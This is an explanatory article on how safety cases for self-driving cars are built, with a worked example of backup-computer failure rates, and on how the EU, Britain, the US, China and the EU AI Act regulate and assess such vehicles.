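A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car can stop safely after losing a computer". An argument explains why several narrower claims support a broader one. The developer keeps dividing claims into narrower ones until each can be supported by a piece of evidence, which may be a test result, a calculation or an inspection.

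A motorway car might have a main computer and a backup that can pull the car over, each with a failure rate of 1,000 FIT. The top claim of the branch is that the loss of one computer does not cause a crash. Nobody can prove that it never will, so the developer restates the claim as a limit under which such losses must leave the car uncontrolled fewer than 5 times in a billion hours. That is half of the ISO 26262 limit of 10 FIT, which leaves the other half for the brakes, steering and sensors.

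| Narrower claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car notices within 0.1 seconds that the main computer has gone silent | Timing tests at full load and the highest permitted temperature |
| The backup is working at that moment | A self-test before every trip, with a measured detection rate |
| No single event stops both computers | Inspection of power, cooling, cables and software, and tests that cut each shared supply |
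| The backup can bring the car to a safe stop | Track tests with the main computer switched off, and simulations of heavier traffic |

Engineers can test the first and last claims together by cutting power to the main computer while the car is moving and recording whether it stops safely. If 300 trials all succeed, the true share of unsafe stops could be as high as 3/300, or 1%, at 95% confidence. One per cent of 1,000 FIT is 10 FIT, twice the limit for the whole branch. If 3,000 trials all succeed, that upper limit falls to 1 FIT.

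For the second claim, suppose the self-test finds 90% of the backup's faults, and the other 10% accumulate at 100 FIT. After 5,000 hours there is a 0.05% chance that the backup has a hidden fault, which contributes 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5 FIT. For the third claim, suppose the inspection supports a figure of 0.2% for failures that affect both computers, which adds 2 FIT. The total is 3.5 FIT, so the claim holds.

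An assessor also has to look for conditions that would make the evidence irrelevant, which is harder than the arithmetic. If all 3,000 trials used a new backup battery on a mild day, they are weak evidence that an old battery could power the steering motor in severe cold. If most of the trials took place in simulation, the result depends on how well the simulator models tyres and other drivers. The 0.2% is based on engineering judgement. If it were 0.4%, the total would be 5.5 FIT and the claim would fail.

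The branch also covers only a computer that stops sending commands. A computer that keeps running but issues wrong commands needs a separate branch, with evidence about the checker. A network that misreads a scene also needs its own branch, and for that failure the developer can't start with a failure rate from a parts catalogue.

### The role of UL 4600

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard, first published in 2020, for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists topics and common mistakes that a safety case has to address, including sensor faults, maintenance errors and software changes. A developer who considers a topic irrelevant has to explain why. The standard also calls for independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for driving and prescribes no sensor or chip. Following it helps a manufacturer find gaps in its safety case before an authority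 does, but does not earn a UN approval.

The standard also asks developers to use safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds on the road. In the example above, a million cars would have about one main-computer failure a day. If the claim that at most one takeover in 1,000 fails were true, the chance of two failed takeovers in the first 30 days would be roughly 1 in 2,300. If that happened, the manufacturer would have to conclude that the claim was almost certainly wrong and withdraw or repair the feature.

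Serious failures are too rare to be the only measure of safety, so developers also look for early signs. The European Commission tested several of these signs on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. Both measures are useful for comparing software versions across a fleet but are not accurate enough to judge a single event.

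### The European Union and Britain

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own approval rules for driverless vehicles that work in a predefined area, travel a fixed route between two hubs or park themselves. The manufacturer has to describe its safe-stop strategy and how the car behaves when a fault occurs. The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than with a human driver in comparable services and situations.

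It does not allow remote staff to drive the car. They may confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary car proposes, or ask a car that has made a safe stop to move to a better place at up to 6 km/h. Tesla's practice of letting remote staff take direct control as a last resort would not fit these rules.

Until 2026, a manufacturer using this route could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting that limit, starting with automated parking. Parking is the easiest case in which to fail safely. A car travelling at the maximum permitted speed of 30 km/h stops within 13 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s² after a half-second delay, and it then blocks a car park aisle instead of a motorway.

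The parking rules also combine a safety case with tests. The manufacturer declares the smallest road user its system can detect, and testers place an object of that size behind a curve, on a ramp and in a parking space. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing and can add scenarios.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 mainly sets out who is legally responsible for a self-driving car. It requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for the car's driving while the system is on, but must respond to a transition demand. Cars without such a person need a licensed operator. Companies that withhold or falsify safety information can face criminal charges, which gives them a strong reason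 to report a weak backup.

The government planned to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027. The first trials of automated passenger services were due in 2026, according to the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

### Federal and Californian practice

The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for automated driving. Manufacturers certify their own cars to general vehicle standards, which include no test of what happens when a driving computer fails.

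Recent federal work has mostly removed obstacles to automated vehicles. In March, NHTSA (2026) proposed dropping the requirement for a gear-position display in automated vehicles without manual controls. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that 14 final rules deleted obsolete text in June, and that commenters told NHTSA manual-control requirements may hold back automated vehicles. These changes make unusual vehicle designs easier to sell without adding any requirement for a backup.

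On July 31, 2026, NHTSA opened a docket for new guidance on automated driving. The proposed chapters include ones on safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and behaviour after a crash, which closely match the failures of recent years. But the guidance will be voluntary, and the comment period runs until July 31, 2027. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

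For now, states can be stricter. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the 2023 crash and barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. The DMV's power to stop a fleet within days is the strongest part of California's approach, but it works only after something has gone wrong in public.

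### China's requirement to leave the lane

China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, on July 30, 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027, and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft GTR but are more detailed.

If the user of a Level 3 car doesn't take over, the car must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes it unsafe to reach the roadside. A backup that can only brake along a stored path would therefore be hard to justify as the normal response, because pulling over also requires side and rear sensing and a planner. The exception for severe failures leaves open how much of this equipment must keep working if the main computer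 fails.

### Why the EU AI Act applies only indirectly

The EU's AI Act imposes strict requirements on high-risk AI systems, but they don't apply directly to a network that steers a car, because cars are covered by vehicle approval law. Instead, the act amends the vehicle laws to make the European Commission take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. A carmaker therefore deals with the vehicle approval authority and doesn't need a separate assessment of its driving network under the AI Act.

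The requirements could still have a considerable effect in future. They cover training data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. They also mention inputs designed to make a model err, which would include a sticker on a stop sign. If the Commission carried that point over into EU vehicle rules, those rules could for the first time require evidence about adversarial patterns. Human oversight will be harder to apply to vehicles, because nobody can supervise each braking decision in an empty robotaxi.

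A Dutch proposal to a UN group in October 2026 takes a similar approach. It would have manufacturers run an audited management system for AI that covers data, training and changes. It would not require product-specific AI tests or a new approval for each model update. This would speed up corrections but would rely heavily on the manufacturer's regression tests.

### Arguments or fixed tests?

One argument for safety cases is that proving a car safe by test driving alone would take too long. An annex to the EU regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that its cars meet this limit, a manufacturer would have to drive them for about 30 million hours without a death. That would take a test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 15 hours a day, about 55 years. A short list of track tests isn't enough either, because a developer can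 tune the network to pass them. A car might pass a test with one neat row of cones and still drive into a freeway closure where the row has a gap.

Safety cases also allow designs that the rule-makers did not foresee. A fixed requirement for two identical computers would have favoured them over a smaller backup of a different design, which may be safer.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the manufacturer writes the argument and produces most of the evidence. Consumer Reports (2026) supports safety cases but warns that, without independent evaluation, they could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also says that comparing the system with a competent and careful human driver is insufficient without objective criteria. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation makes the same criticism of the benchmark, but it opposes assessment before deployment in the United States and argues that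 no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the GTR envisages.

The Alliance's members would be under review, so its view of assessors is not neutral. The Dutch authority's 3,000 hours of testing with Tesla's supervised system suggest that a regulator can do substantial work, but that system has a driver as its backup, and most of the assessment is unpublished. If regulators lack the capacity, that is also a reason to build it before large fleets arrive. The carmakers' objection to open-ended demands is stronger, because the GTR does not define how many scenarios are enough, so two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same car.

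Much of this dispute is avoidable when the failure is the loss of a computer. A computer, a power supply or a connection can go dead in only a few ways, and a tester can produce each of them on demand. An authority could cut power to each computer in turn, at top speed, on a bend and with a worn backup battery, and require a safe stop every time. A few dozen trials would not prove a rate of 1 FIT, but they would show if the second chip lacked the spare capacity to drive the car. This test would be a sensible minimum alongside the safety case, but the GTR leaves confirmatory tests to each country, so a manufacturer may never face it.

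No comparable list exists for the ways a network can misread a road, and end-to-end models make safety even harder to demonstrate. Japan told a UN group in October 2026 that these models' decisions are difficult to inspect, reproduce and trace after a crash, and proposed examining whether such systems need separate requirements. At the same meeting, Britain raised another gap: how a car should perform when expected remote support does not arrive. The stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan have made that question urgent.

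Evidence from the road has to make up for some of this uncertainty. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, calls operational experience the true test in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). Consumer Reports wants US crash reports to include the distance driven, any system failure, any attempt at a safe stop and any use of remote help. With that data, a regulator could calculate how often safe stops fail. AAMVA (2026), which represents North American vehicle administrators, proposes a central repository where authorities can find patterns across jurisdictions. If a fault in a fleet's software caused one odd stop in each of ten cities, authorities could then see that the stops had the same cause.
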